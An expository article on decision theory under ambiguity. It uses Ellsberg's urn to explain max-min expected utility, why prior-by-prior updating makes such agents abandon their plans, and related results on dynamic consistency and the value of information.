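# Learning and Ambiguity in Updateless and Max-Min Decision Rules

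## What do updating, planning ahead and ambiguity mean here?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know the outcome of its choice. In the standard account, the agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty that the agent does not express as a single probability distribution. The agent may instead use a set of distributions. Max-min expected utility is one cautious rule for doing this, and it ranks options by their worst average payoff over the set. The rule is simple for a single choice but becomes difficult when the agent learns something between making a plan and carrying it out, because the plan that ranked highest beforehand may no longer rank highest afterwards.

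### States, acts and plans

A *state* is a full description of whatever the agent is unsure about. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state, so a bet is an act. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Given a distribution P over states, the *expected utility* of an act f is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

A *prior* is a distribution that the agent holds before it observes anything.

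An urn will serve as the example throughout. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, drew attention to a class of choices in which many sensible people do not follow the standard account and, on reflection, do not want to. His best-known case is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in a proportion that the agent does not know. Someone draws one ball at random, and the agent bets on its colour. The states are the three colours, with probabilities

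P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = b, P(yellow) = 2/3 − b,

where b can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A winning bet pays a utility of 1 and a losing bet pays 0, so the expected utility of a bet is simply its chance of winning.

An observation rules out some of the states. Suppose someone looks at the ball and reports only whether it is yellow. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each remaining state is its old probability divided by the total old probability of the remaining states. If an agent's prior has b = 1/4, the probability of the report "not yellow" is 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. After that report, the probability of red is (1/3)/(7/12) = 4/7 and the probability of black is 3/7.

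A *plan*, or policy, lists what the agent will do after each possible observation. "If the ball is not yellow, bet on red" is part of a plan for the urn. Under a given plan, the state determines the observation, the action and the outcome. A plan is therefore an act like any other, and the agent can compute its expected utility before observing anything.

### Why one prior causes no trouble

With a single prior it makes no difference whether the agent settles its whole plan in advance or waits for the observation and then decides. The expected utility of a plan π splits into one term for each observation o:

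EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) · [ Σₛ P(s | o) · u(π(o), s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the action π(o), computed with the updated probabilities. It depends only on what the plan prescribes after o. The weight P(o) is the same for every plan, provided that the agent's choice does not affect which observation arrives. Choosing the best action after each observation therefore gives the largest possible total. Conversely, a plan with the largest total must choose a best action after every observation of positive probability, because replacing a worse action with a better one would raise the total.

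The urn gives a numerical example. The prior still has b = 1/4, and the agent chooses between red and black after the report "not yellow". If a yellow ball pays nothing, the plan to bet on red is worth 1/3 and the plan to bet on black is worth 1/4. If a yellow ball instead pays 1 under either plan, both plans gain 5/12, the probability of yellow, and are worth 3/4 and 2/3. Red is ahead by 1/12 either way, so the agent can ignore the payoff on yellow both when it plans and after it learns that the ball is not yellow.

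Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, regard this agreement as the main justification for Bayes' rule. Under expected utility, Bayesian updating guarantees that the agent will still want to follow its plan. Conversely, if updating assigns one probability distribution to each event that could occur, only the Bayesian distributions give that guarantee.

### What the urn does to a single prior

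The agent faces two choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on black, and the second is between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". When researchers offer people these choices, most pick red in the first and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the bets whose odds they know.

No single prior yields both preferences. An expected-utility maximiser prefers red to black only if the probability b it assigns to black is less than 1/3. It prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if 2/3 > 1 − b, which means b > 1/3. Changing the utility function doesn't help either, since there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers winning.

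The relevant axiom is the *sure-thing principle* of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 system derives a single prior from an agent's preferences. If two acts pay the same in some state, that common payoff should not affect the choice between them. Bets on red and black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Raising this common payoff to 1 turns them into bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so an agent that prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The defence of the principle, as Ellsberg reports it, already relies on imagined observations. Suppose that a person would choose red on learning that the ball was not yellow, and would be indifferent on learning that it was. Black is not the better choice in either case, so the person should not prefer it without knowing whether the ball is yellow.

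The argument leaves out that two uncertain quantities can cancel. Black and yellow balls always total sixty, so adding a prize on yellow to a bet on black gives a known 2/3 chance of winning. Adding the same prize to a bet on red turns a known 1/3 chance into an unknown one, somewhere between 1/3 and 1. The payoff on yellow therefore matters to an agent that cares how well it knows the odds, even though that payoff is the same for both bets.

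Ellsberg also made the point with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people said they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether they were betting on red or on black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both bets, which is just as hard to reconcile with a single prior. Ellsberg gathered this evidence informally, by asking people to think through hypothetical choices and giving them time to reconsider. Some changed their answers when they saw the conflict with the axioms, but others, including Savage, kept theirs.

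Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, thought the choices were a mistake and offered an argument against them. In his argument, a fair coin determines which bet the agent gets. Under option A, the agent gets the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under option B, it gets the bet on black on heads and the bet on "red or yellow" on tails. A person with the usual preferences likes A's bet better however the coin lands, so Raiffa argued that they ought to prefer A. Yet both options give a chance of exactly 1/2 of winning, whatever the colour of the ball. A red ball, for example, wins under A only on heads and under B only on tails. A defender of the choices can reply that the coin has changed the problem, because the two ambiguous bets in option B offset each other before the toss and only one of them remains afterwards. The defender can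 add that Raiffa assumes the kind of principle in dispute when he insists that a preference after each result must carry over to the whole option. This reply has some force, but a defender who gives it concedes that this agent's valuation of an option depends on whether it evaluates the option before or after the coin lands.

### The max-min rule

The max-min rule replaces the single prior with a *set of priors*, C, which contains every distribution that the agent treats as admissible before any observation. The value of an act is its lowest expected utility over the set:

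V(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

The agent chooses the act with the highest V. For the urn, C contains one distribution for each value of b from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where the minimum lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | every b |
| Black | b | 0 | b = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | b = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | every b |

Red beats black by 1/3 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3. The rule reproduces the common choices because it lets b vary between bets. It evaluates black as if the urn held no black balls, and "red or yellow" as if the urn held no yellow ones.

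The max-min rule ranks each bet by its worst *average* payoff, calculated using any probabilities the agent does know, such as the 1/3 for red. Ranking the bets by their worst possible payoff would make all four equal, because each of them can lose.

The agent does not have to be as pessimistic as the table suggests. Ellsberg described people who do not expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimate implies. One such rule values an act at a weighted average of its expected utility under a best estimate and its minimum expected utility over the full set. With a best estimate of b = 1/3 and a weight of 3/4 on it, a bet on black is worth 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4. This equals the plain max-min value over a smaller set in which b runs only from 1/4 to 5/12. Hanany and Klibanoff use this range for the unknown colours in an urn with the same proportions.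 The four bets are then worth 1/3, 1/4, 7/12 and 2/3, and the agent still has both of the usual preferences. The width of the set determines how much the agent will give up to avoid ambiguity. The full range from 0 to 2/3 is the extreme case, and it keeps the arithmetic easy.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They took the agent's preferences between acts as given and asked under what conditions those preferences have the max-min form. In their framework, the outcome of an act can itself be a lottery with known odds, so two acts can be mixed. Whichever colour of ball is drawn, a half-and-half mixture of two bets gives the agent an even chance of receiving what the first bet pays for that colour or what the second pays.

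Most theories of rational choice share several of the conditions. The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. If one act is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse. A further condition excludes an agent that is indifferent between all acts. The two distinctive axioms are about mixing.

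*Certainty-independence* requires that if an agent prefers f to g, it also prefers f mixed with a constant act, which gives the same thing in every state, to g mixed with the same act in the same proportion. Savage's theory and its relatives require more, that the preference survive mixing with any act. A max-min agent violates this stronger requirement in the urn example. It prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. Suppose each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. The mixture of red and yellow has an expected utility of ½ × (1/3 + 2/3 − b) = 1/2 − b/2, which falls to 1/6 when b = 2/3. The mixture of black and yellow has an expected utility of ½ × (b + 2/3 − b) = 1/3 for every b. The agent's preference reverses because yellow hedges black but not red. A constant act cannot hedge anything, so mixing with one leaves the ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue for the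 weaker axiom on the psychological ground that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

*Uncertainty aversion* says that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as well as either. The max-min agent values a bet on black at 0. It also values a bet on yellow at 0, because that bet's expected utility, 2/3 − b, falls to 0 when b = 2/3. It values the half-and-half mixture of the two at 1/3, so it prefers to hedge, which the axiom allows.

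Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, given the conditions that every theory of this type shares, an agent satisfies both mixing axioms exactly when the max-min formula represents its preferences for some utility function and some closed, convex set C of priors. (A set is convex when it contains every weighted average of its members.) Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine C uniquely. An observer could therefore in principle infer C from the agent's choices, as with Savage's single prior, and the agent need not be aware of having a set of priors. The theorem covers a single choice at one time, so it includes no observations and no rule for changing C when evidence arrives.

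### Consistency over time

Such an agent copes well with new evidence if it meets two requirements. An agent with a single prior meets both, so it is easy to mistake them for one requirement.

*Dynamic consistency* means that the plan that was best beforehand is still best after each observation. Hanany and Klibanoff define it more carefully. Suppose an agent chose plan g from a set of feasible plans, and event E then occurs. Dynamic consistency requires that g still be at least as good as every feasible plan that matches g outside E. Without this restriction, some regrets would wrongly count as inconsistency. For example, someone who has divided a fixed budget between several bets will always wish, once one of them has won, that they had put the whole budget on it. But doing so would also have changed what happened in the other cases.

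In this literature, *consequentialism* is the requirement that an agent choosing after an observation ignore what would have happened under other observations. It is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. If a consequentialist agent has learned that the ball is not yellow and must choose between red and black, its choice does not depend on whether a yellow ball would have paid 1 or 0.

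Meeting both requirements is useful in practice because it lets the agent find its best plan by dynamic programming, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the present (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2024, *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*). Otherwise, the agent may have to compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of possible observations. But allowing for an aversion to ambiguity generally means giving up one of the two requirements, as Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues note in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*.

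When an agent's preferences change partway through a plan, what it does depends on what it expects of itself. Suppose a man plans to go to a party and leave at ten, but at ten he will want to stay. If he is *naive*, he doesn't foresee this change, so he goes intending to leave at ten and then stays. If he is *sophisticated*, he foresees that he will stay, so he doesn't count "go and leave at ten" as an available plan. He either chooses between staying late and not going, or arranges beforehand for someone to collect him. If he is *resolute*, he goes and leaves at ten because that was the plan, however the evening is going.

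The same types appear in the theory of ambiguity. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) observes that models which accept dynamic inconsistency must add an assumption about behaviour, such as naive ignorance of the problem or backward induction. The sophisticated agent uses backward induction, working out what it will do at the last stage, taking that as fixed, and choosing its earlier steps accordingly. The idea of the resolute agent goes back to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who argued around 1990 that later choices may properly depend on earlier ones. The economist Mark Machina had reached a similar view in 1989. Both were willing to give up consequentialism to keep the plan. An ordinary sophisticated agent gives up the plan wherever it knows it would not carry it out, while a naive agent gives it up without having intended to.

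### Where the question came from

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which numerical probabilities apply, from uncertainty, to which they do not. In the following decades Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage appeared to dissolve the distinction. They proposed to infer an agent's probabilities from the bets it would accept, and showed that anyone whose bets satisfied a few plausible constraints behaved as if every uncertainty were a risk. Their work turned Knight's claim into one about behaviour, which gave Ellsberg a way to argue for it. Some uncertainties are not risks if thoughtful people choose bets on them that violate the constraints.

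Max-min also has a separate origin in statistics. In Abraham Wald's theory, which he set out in full in 1950, a statistician selects a *decision function*, a rule that assigns a decision to every possible sample, before seeing any data. The minimax criterion selects the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite Wald's view that this is reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it, and they show that their axioms lead to the same criterion if C is the set of distributions that the statistical problem allows. A decision function is a plan in the sense defined above, and because Wald's statistician evaluates it once, in advance, he does not need to work out what to prefer after the sample arrives.

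After 1989, economists applied the max-min model to markets and other settings in which people learn and act repeatedly, so they needed a rule for revising a set of priors. In much of the work since then, they have looked for rules, or restrictions on the set, that limit violations of either consistency or consequentialism. A different line of thought began in 2009, when Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* on the discussion forum LessWrong. In this theory, the agent chooses a plan from its prior standpoint and carries it out without re-evaluating it on new evidence.

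## Why does a max-min agent depart from its own plan after updating?

The most direct way to revise a set of priors is *prior-by-prior updating*, also called full Bayesian updating. The agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keeps all the results. It can then reject the plan it originally ranked highest, even though its tastes haven't changed and it foresaw the observation. This can happen even with the 90-ball urn.

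### The reversal in the urn

Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. A yellow ball pays 1 whatever the agent does. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on red or on black, and a correct bet pays 1. As before, b is the probability of black and can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

| | Bet on red if not yellow | Bet on black if not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility beforehand | 1 − b | 2/3 |
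| Lowest value beforehand | 1/3, at b = 2/3 | 2/3, at every b |
| Chance of winning after "not yellow" | 1/(1 + 3b) | 3b/(1 + 3b) |
| Lowest value after "not yellow" | 1/3, at b = 2/3 | 0, at b = 0 |

Beforehand, the agent prefers the plan to bet on black, which has a worst-case value of 2/3, to the plan to bet on red, which has a worst-case value of 1/3. After the report "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red. It therefore carries out the plan it originally valued at 1/3 instead of the one it valued at 2/3.

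The agent need not be extremely pessimistic to reverse its plan. With the narrower range that Hanany and Klibanoff use, from 1/4 to 5/12, it still plans to bet on black. After "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 4/9 and the bet on black 3/7, so the agent again switches to red. If b runs from b₀ to b₁, the agent plans to bet on black when b₁ is above 1/3, and prefers red after updating when b₀ × b₁ is below 1/9. Any range centred on 1/3 meets both conditions, however narrow it is.

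An agent with a lopsided range for b can avoid the reversal when yellow pays 1. If b runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the agent plans to bet on black and still wants to after the report "not yellow". But the same agent reverses its plan if yellow pays 0. It plans to bet on red, which is worth 1/3 against 0.3 for black, and after "not yellow" it switches to black, which is then worth about 0.47 against 0.4 for red.

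In the urn example, the agent changes its mind after one of the two possible reports, but Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which it does so after both. The agent sees a signal, 0 or 1, and then predicts a second quantity, also 0 or 1. It knows that the quantity is 1 with probability 2/3, but not how the signal relates to it. Its best plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal, which is right two times in three. After either signal, however, the updated probability that the quantity is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, an effect known as dilation. The agent's best choice under the max-min rule is then to toss a fair coin, so it knows before the signal arrives that it will abandon its plan.

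### One prior for the whole plan, or one for each observation

When the agent evaluates a whole plan, it has to use the same b for every report, so under the plan to bet on black, extra yellow balls offset any shortage of black ones. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, this offset is gone, and the agent evaluates the bet on black at b = 0.

The expected utility of the plan to bet on black is

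P(yellow) · 1 + P(not yellow) · P(black | not yellow).

The plan to bet on black after "not yellow" is worth 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 0 = 2/3 at b = 0 and 0 · 1 + 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 at b = 2/3. An agent that works backwards takes the worst-case value of the bet on black after "not yellow", which is 0, and weights it by the worst-case probability of reaching that point, which is 1, so it values the whole plan at 0. But the probability of "not yellow" is 1 only if b = 2/3, while the conditional probability of black is 0 only if b = 0, and no urn satisfies both. For the plan to bet on red, b = 2/3 is the worst case at both steps, so both methods give 1/3.

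For any plan and any set of priors,

min over P of Σₒ P(o) · E_P[u | o] ≥ min over P of Σₒ P(o) · (min over Q of E_Q[u | o]),

where E_P[u | o] is the plan's expected utility under P after the observation o, and both P and Q range over the set. The left side is the value of the plan as a whole. The right side is its value to an agent that works backwards and picks a new worst prior after each observation. The gap between them is 2/3 for black and 0 for red, which is enough to change the ranking. With a single prior there is no gap, and there is none for *rectangular* sets, which already contain every such combination of probabilities.

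Grünwald and Halpern explain the two rankings as solutions to two different games. In each, the agent plays against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. The bookie picks before the observation in the first game and after both players have seen it in the second. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the agent's equilibrium strategy in the first game is the plan that is max-min optimal beforehand, and in the second it is the choice that is max-min optimal after prior-by-prior updating.

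In the urn's early game, the bookie must choose b before the draw, and the plan to bet on black is worth at least 2/3 whatever b is. In the late game, the bookie can wait for "not yellow" and then choose b = 0 against a bet on black or b = 2/3 against a bet on red. Grünwald and Halpern allow the agent to randomise, and its safest reply in the late game is a fair coin toss between red and black, which wins at least half the time. Randomising makes the reversal less extreme but doesn't remove it, because as a plan the coin toss is worth only 1/2 beforehand, compared with 2/3 for black.

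The timing also determines what the agent can infer. In another of their examples, the agent again predicts a quantity from a signal, but the set contains just two distributions:

- Under the first, the signal is 0 with probability 0.99. The quantity is then 1 with probability 0.99 if the signal is 0, and with probability 0.01 if the signal is 1.
- Under the second, the signal is 0 with probability 0.01. The quantity is then 1 with probability 0.01 if the signal is 0, and with probability 0.99 if the signal is 1.

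(Grünwald and Halpern use a small number ε in place of 0.01.) An agent that always predicts 1 is right about 98% of the time under either distribution. If the signal is 0 in the early game, the agent can be almost certain that the bookie picked the first distribution, so it should keep predicting 1. In the late game the bookie has not yet picked, so the signal gives no information about the choice, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin. An agent that updates prior by prior behaves as if it were always in the late game. It takes a distribution that gave the signal a probability of about 1% as seriously as one that made the signal nearly certain.

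Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing, because the right strategy for that game is the same before and after the observation. The early game is the natural description of an urn, because someone filled the urn before the draw and its contents do not change in response to the report. But they also point out that most agents do not face a bookie and know only that the true distribution lies somewhere in the set. For these agents, the two games make the possible assumptions explicit but do not determine which to adopt.

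### Why a different update rule does not solve the problem

Revising the set of priors in some other way does not help if the agent still ignores what would have happened under other observations, as Hanany and Klibanoff show by comparing the two versions of the problem. The best plan is to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1, but a consequentialist agent must make the same choice after "not yellow" in both versions, whatever its update rule.

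If the agent is indifferent between red and black after the report, it can carry out either plan without acting against its preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this exception by adding a third option, a safe payment of 3/5 that the agent can take after "not yellow". Before the report, a plan to take the payment is worth 1/5 if yellow pays 0 and 3/5 if yellow pays 1, so the best plans are still red, at 1/3, and black, at 2/3. To follow both plans, the agent must find red at least as good as a sure 3/5 when yellow pays 0, and black at least as good as a sure 3/5 when yellow pays 1. Every distribution in its updated set would then have to give each colour a probability of at least 3/5, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1.

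The general argument takes only a few lines. Let fEh stand for the act that pays what f pays if event E occurs and what h pays if it does not. Call an agent *fully* dynamically consistent if it prefers f to g after E exactly when it prefers fEh to gEh beforehand. This covers every pair of acts, whereas the definition in terms of the best plan covers only the plan the agent chose. If the agent is also a consequentialist, its preference after E does not depend on h. So for any two acts h and h′,

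fEh ≽ gEh ⇔ f ≽ g after E ⇔ fEh′ ≽ gEh′,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The two ends of this chain together make up Savage's sure-thing principle. A max-min agent with the usual preferences in the urn violates that principle, so it cannot have both properties for every event.

Three well-known results build on this argument under different assumptions. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates a version he first published in 1988. He requires a rule of behaviour that covers every finite decision tree and every smaller tree that remains after the agent has moved past some point. The trees can contain choices, lotteries with known positive probabilities, and events with unknown probabilities. The agent's behaviour must make sense as an attempt to avoid *predictably regrettable* consequences. In an example Hammond borrows from Savage,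 a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, though he would never pay that much for the radio if he already had the car. His regret would come from a mistake he could have foreseen rather than from bad luck.

Hammond proves that preferences can support such a rule exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom of expected utility theory and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. The sure-thing condition comes from trees in which the agent first learns whether E has occurred and then, if it has, chooses between f and g. What remains after E is a tree in its own right, and it no longer includes the payoffs outside E. The independence axiom follows in the same way from a tree that starts with a lottery instead of an uncertain event. If preferences are also continuous and tastes do not vary from state to state, the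 agent must maximise expected utility under a single prior that gives every state a positive probability. Hammond explicitly rules out agents who replace that prior with a range of ambiguous probabilities.

*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) derives the claim in its title from Savage's axioms, with dynamic consistency replacing the sure-thing principle. If event C overlaps with neither A nor B, a consistent agent that ignores other branches and would rather bet on A than on B must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C". Its bets then rank events additively, as a probability distribution does, unlike the usual choices in the urn.

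Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms that include dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Part of his contribution was to formally prove connections that nobody had explicitly proved in a framework where all probabilities are subjective. He gave separate names to the two directions of dynamic consistency, as Faro and Lefort (2019) report in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*. *Consistency of implementation* means that an act the agent prefers before the event remains preferable after it. *Information is valuable* means that an act the agent prefers after the event was already preferable before it. The reversal in the urn violates both, because the agent strictly prefers one act before the report and the other after it.

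Economists disagree about whether these results cast doubt on theories of ambiguity aversion. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that they do, because the theories' consequences over time are so unreasonable. They objected, among other things, that an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that this behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity.

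Siniscalchi's side has a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as a refutation. The derivation shows that the two premises together imply the sure-thing principle, so a person who rejects the principle after thinking about the urn has a reason to reject one of the premises. Hammond can answer that his premises are appealing on their own, since they concern avoidable mistakes in sequences of choices and do not mention the principle. The remaining dispute is over whether an agent partway through a tree should behave as if the tree had started there.

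The results also require consistency for every possible event. An agent that will only learn whether the ball is yellow does not need to be consistent about reports of "not red". Some sets of priors make an agent consistent for the events it can learn but not for every event. This does not help an agent that makes Ellsberg's choices about the urn and is about to learn whether the ball is yellow.

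### What prior-by-prior updating does preserve

An agent that updates prior by prior is consistent in a narrower sense, when it compares acts with a sure payment. Pires (2002) states this as an axiom in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. If the agent is indifferent between an act f and a constant payment y after learning that E occurred, then before learning this it must be indifferent between y for certain and an act that gives f if E occurs and y if it does not.

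The bet on red is an example. After the agent learns "not yellow", the bet is worth 1/3 to it. Before learning this, the agent can evaluate an act that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow. The act's expected utility is 1/3 + 1/3 · (2/3 − b), which is lowest at b = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. The agent therefore values the act at 1/3, as the axiom requires.

The general proof is short. Let k be the lowest expected utility of f after E, and let the agent receive k if E does not occur. Under a prior p, the expected utility of the combined act is

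p(E) · E_p[f | E] + (1 − p(E)) · k = k + p(E) · (E_p[f | E] − k).

The bracket is never negative, because k is the minimum, and it is zero for the prior that produces the minimum. The combined act is therefore worth k.

Pires also proves a converse. She assumes that after each event the agent still follows a max-min rule, ignores payoffs outside the event, and has the same tastes as before. If the agent also satisfies her axiom, and every prior gives E positive probability, its updated set must be the one that prior-by-prior updating produces. If the agent left out the updated version of some prior, some act would look worse under the missing distribution than under all the others, and the combined act would be worth less than k beforehand. If the agent instead added a distribution that does not come from any prior, the bracket would be positive under every prior for some act, and the combined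 act would be worth more than k. This second step fails if some prior gives E zero probability, because the combined act is worth exactly k under that prior.

Under the axiom, the agent must therefore keep even those priors that made the observation very unlikely. Pires accepts that some will find this extreme, but argues that a cautious agent would not discard a distribution unless it was sure that the distribution was wrong. The agent's behaviour in Grünwald and Halpern's two-distribution example is hard to defend this way, because a distribution that the signal has almost ruled out leads the agent to give up a prediction that was right 98% of the time.

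Siniscalchi (2001), in *Bayesian Updating for General Maxmin Expected Utility Preferences*, characterises the same update rule by consequentialism and *constant-act dynamic consistency*. Under the second condition, if the agent prefers f to a constant payment y after learning E, and f pays at least y in every state outside E, then the agent must also prefer f to y beforehand. Likewise, if the agent prefers y to f after learning E, and f pays no more than y in every state outside E, then the agent must prefer y to f beforehand.

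In the urn, where yellow pays 1, the condition applies to the plan to bet on red. After "not yellow" the bet on red is better than a sure 1/4, and yellow pays more than 1/4, so the whole plan must be worth more than 1/4, and it is. Neither half of the condition applies to the plan to bet on black, because after "not yellow" the agent prefers a sure 1/2 to the bet, but yellow pays more than 1/2. The agent can therefore value the whole plan at 2/3, more than the sure 1/2 that it will prefer after the report. Comparisons with a constant are safe because a constant payment has no uncertainty for another branch to offset, which is also why certainty-independence holds for max-min agents. The reversal arises between two uncertain plans, only one of which benefits from such an offset.

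### Why Bewley's incomplete preferences behave differently

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed another way to choose with a set of priors. Under his rule, the agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. If the acts rank differently under different priors, the agent has no preference between them. Its preferences are then incomplete, which Hammond's conditions do not allow.

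In the urn, where yellow pays 1, the plan to bet on red has higher expected utility than the plan to bet on black if b is below 1/3, and lower if b is above 1/3. Bewley's agent cannot rank the two plans. After the agent learns "not yellow", red is more likely than black exactly when b is below 1/3, so the agent still cannot rank them and no preference has reversed.

This holds for any two acts f and g that differ only within E. Under each prior p,

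EU_p(f) − EU_p(g) = p(E) · (E_p[f | E] − E_p[g | E]).

If p(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the priors agree about f and g beforehand exactly when they agree after E. Bewley's agent compares the two acts under one prior at a time, reasoning under each as an ordinary Bayesian would. A max-min agent finds the minimum for each act separately, often under different priors, and then compares the minima. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove that prior-by-prior updating is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency for Bewley's preferences. Faro and Lefort describe the equivalence as a kind of "folk theorem" that Bewley and others had already discussed.

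The drawback is that the agent often gets no guidance, and careless choices between unranked options can add up to a loss. Suppose the agent plans to bet on black. It swaps this plan for a bet on red, which it cannot rank against black. It then swaps red for a bet on black with a fee of 0.01 deducted from every payoff, which it cannot rank against red. It never moves to an option it considers worse than the one it holds, yet it ends up with a plan that is worse than its original one under every prior. Bewley's remedy is *inertia*, under which the agent leaves its current plan only for one it prefers, so an agent that has planned to bet on black will do so. Beissner and Zierhut note that inertia is controversial, partly because it lacks an axiomatic foundation.

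Faro and Lefort combine the two approaches by giving the agent two sets of preferences with the same priors. Its *objective* preferences follow Bewley's rule and cover the comparisons that it could justify to others. Its *subjective* preferences are complete and take over when it has to choose. Two axioms connect the objective preferences before E with the subjective ones after it:

- If the agent can justify beforehand that it is at least as good to have f in place of g on E, it must find f at least as good as g after E.
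- If it cannot justify beforehand that f on E, with a constant payment x elsewhere, is at least as good as x for certain, it must prefer x to f after E.

Faro and Lefort derive from these axioms and some milder conditions that, after learning E, the agent follows the max-min rule with prior-by-prior updating. Pires had assumed that the agent follows the max-min rule after learning E.

In the urn example, the axioms lead to the reversal through comparisons with a sure payment of 0.1. A bet on red that also pays 0.1 on yellow has an expected utility of at least 1/3 under every prior, so after learning "not yellow" the agent must find red at least as good as 0.1. A bet on black that also pays 0.1 on yellow is worth only about 0.07 if b = 0, so the agent cannot justify taking it over a sure 0.1. After learning "not yellow", the agent must therefore prefer 0.1 to black, which means it prefers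 red to black.

Faro and Lefort argue that such an agent need not be dynamically consistent in its subjective preferences, because it uses them only when it has to choose and the evidence does not settle the choice. On this view, the agent in the urn example never reverses a judgement that it could have defended to others. However, it also has to choose when it makes its plan, and the max-min rule then selects the bet on black, which gives it a 2/3 chance of a payoff whatever the urn contains. Switching to red after the report reduces that guaranteed chance to 1/3.

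## What does the conflict cost, in theory and in experiments?

An agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. But a max-min agent that updates prior by prior may expect to do worse with the evidence than without it, and may then pay not to see it.

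### Good's theorem

Suppose that an agent must choose an action a and can first make an observation o. The observation costs nothing, and making it does not affect the events that determine whether the action succeeds. If the agent chooses without looking, its expected utility is

maxₐ Σₒ P(o) · E[u(a) | o].

If it looks first, its expected utility is

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[u(a) | o].

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because an agent that looks can take the action it would have taken without looking, whatever it observes. It is larger if some observation of positive probability would make a different action strictly better.

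An agent wins 1 if it correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from the 90-ball urn. Its prior gives black a probability of 1/4, yellow 5/12 and red 1/3. Without any report, the agent names yellow and wins with probability 5/12. If it first hears whether the ball is yellow, it names yellow when the ball is yellow and red when it is not, and wins with probability 5/12 + 1/3 = 3/4. The report is therefore worth 1/3 to the agent.

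### What a max-min agent would pay not to know

In the version of the urn where a yellow ball pays 1 whatever the agent does, a max-min agent values the plan to bet on black at 2/3 and the plan to bet on red at 1/3. It bets on black if it hears no report. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch to red after hearing the report, so it would accept a deduction of up to 1/3 from every payoff to avoid hearing it.

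Good's proof fails here because the max-min agent, although it can still bet on black after the report, no longer wants to.

The amount the agent would pay to avoid the report depends on the width of the set of priors. If the probability of black runs from 1/3 − d to 1/3 + d, the plan to bet on red is worth 2/3 − d, and the agent would pay up to d. With Hanany and Klibanoff's narrower range, from 1/4 to 5/12, it would pay up to 1/12. An agent that faces the full range but can randomise would toss a fair coin after "not yellow" and would pay up to 1/6, the difference between 2/3 and the coin toss's value of 1/2.

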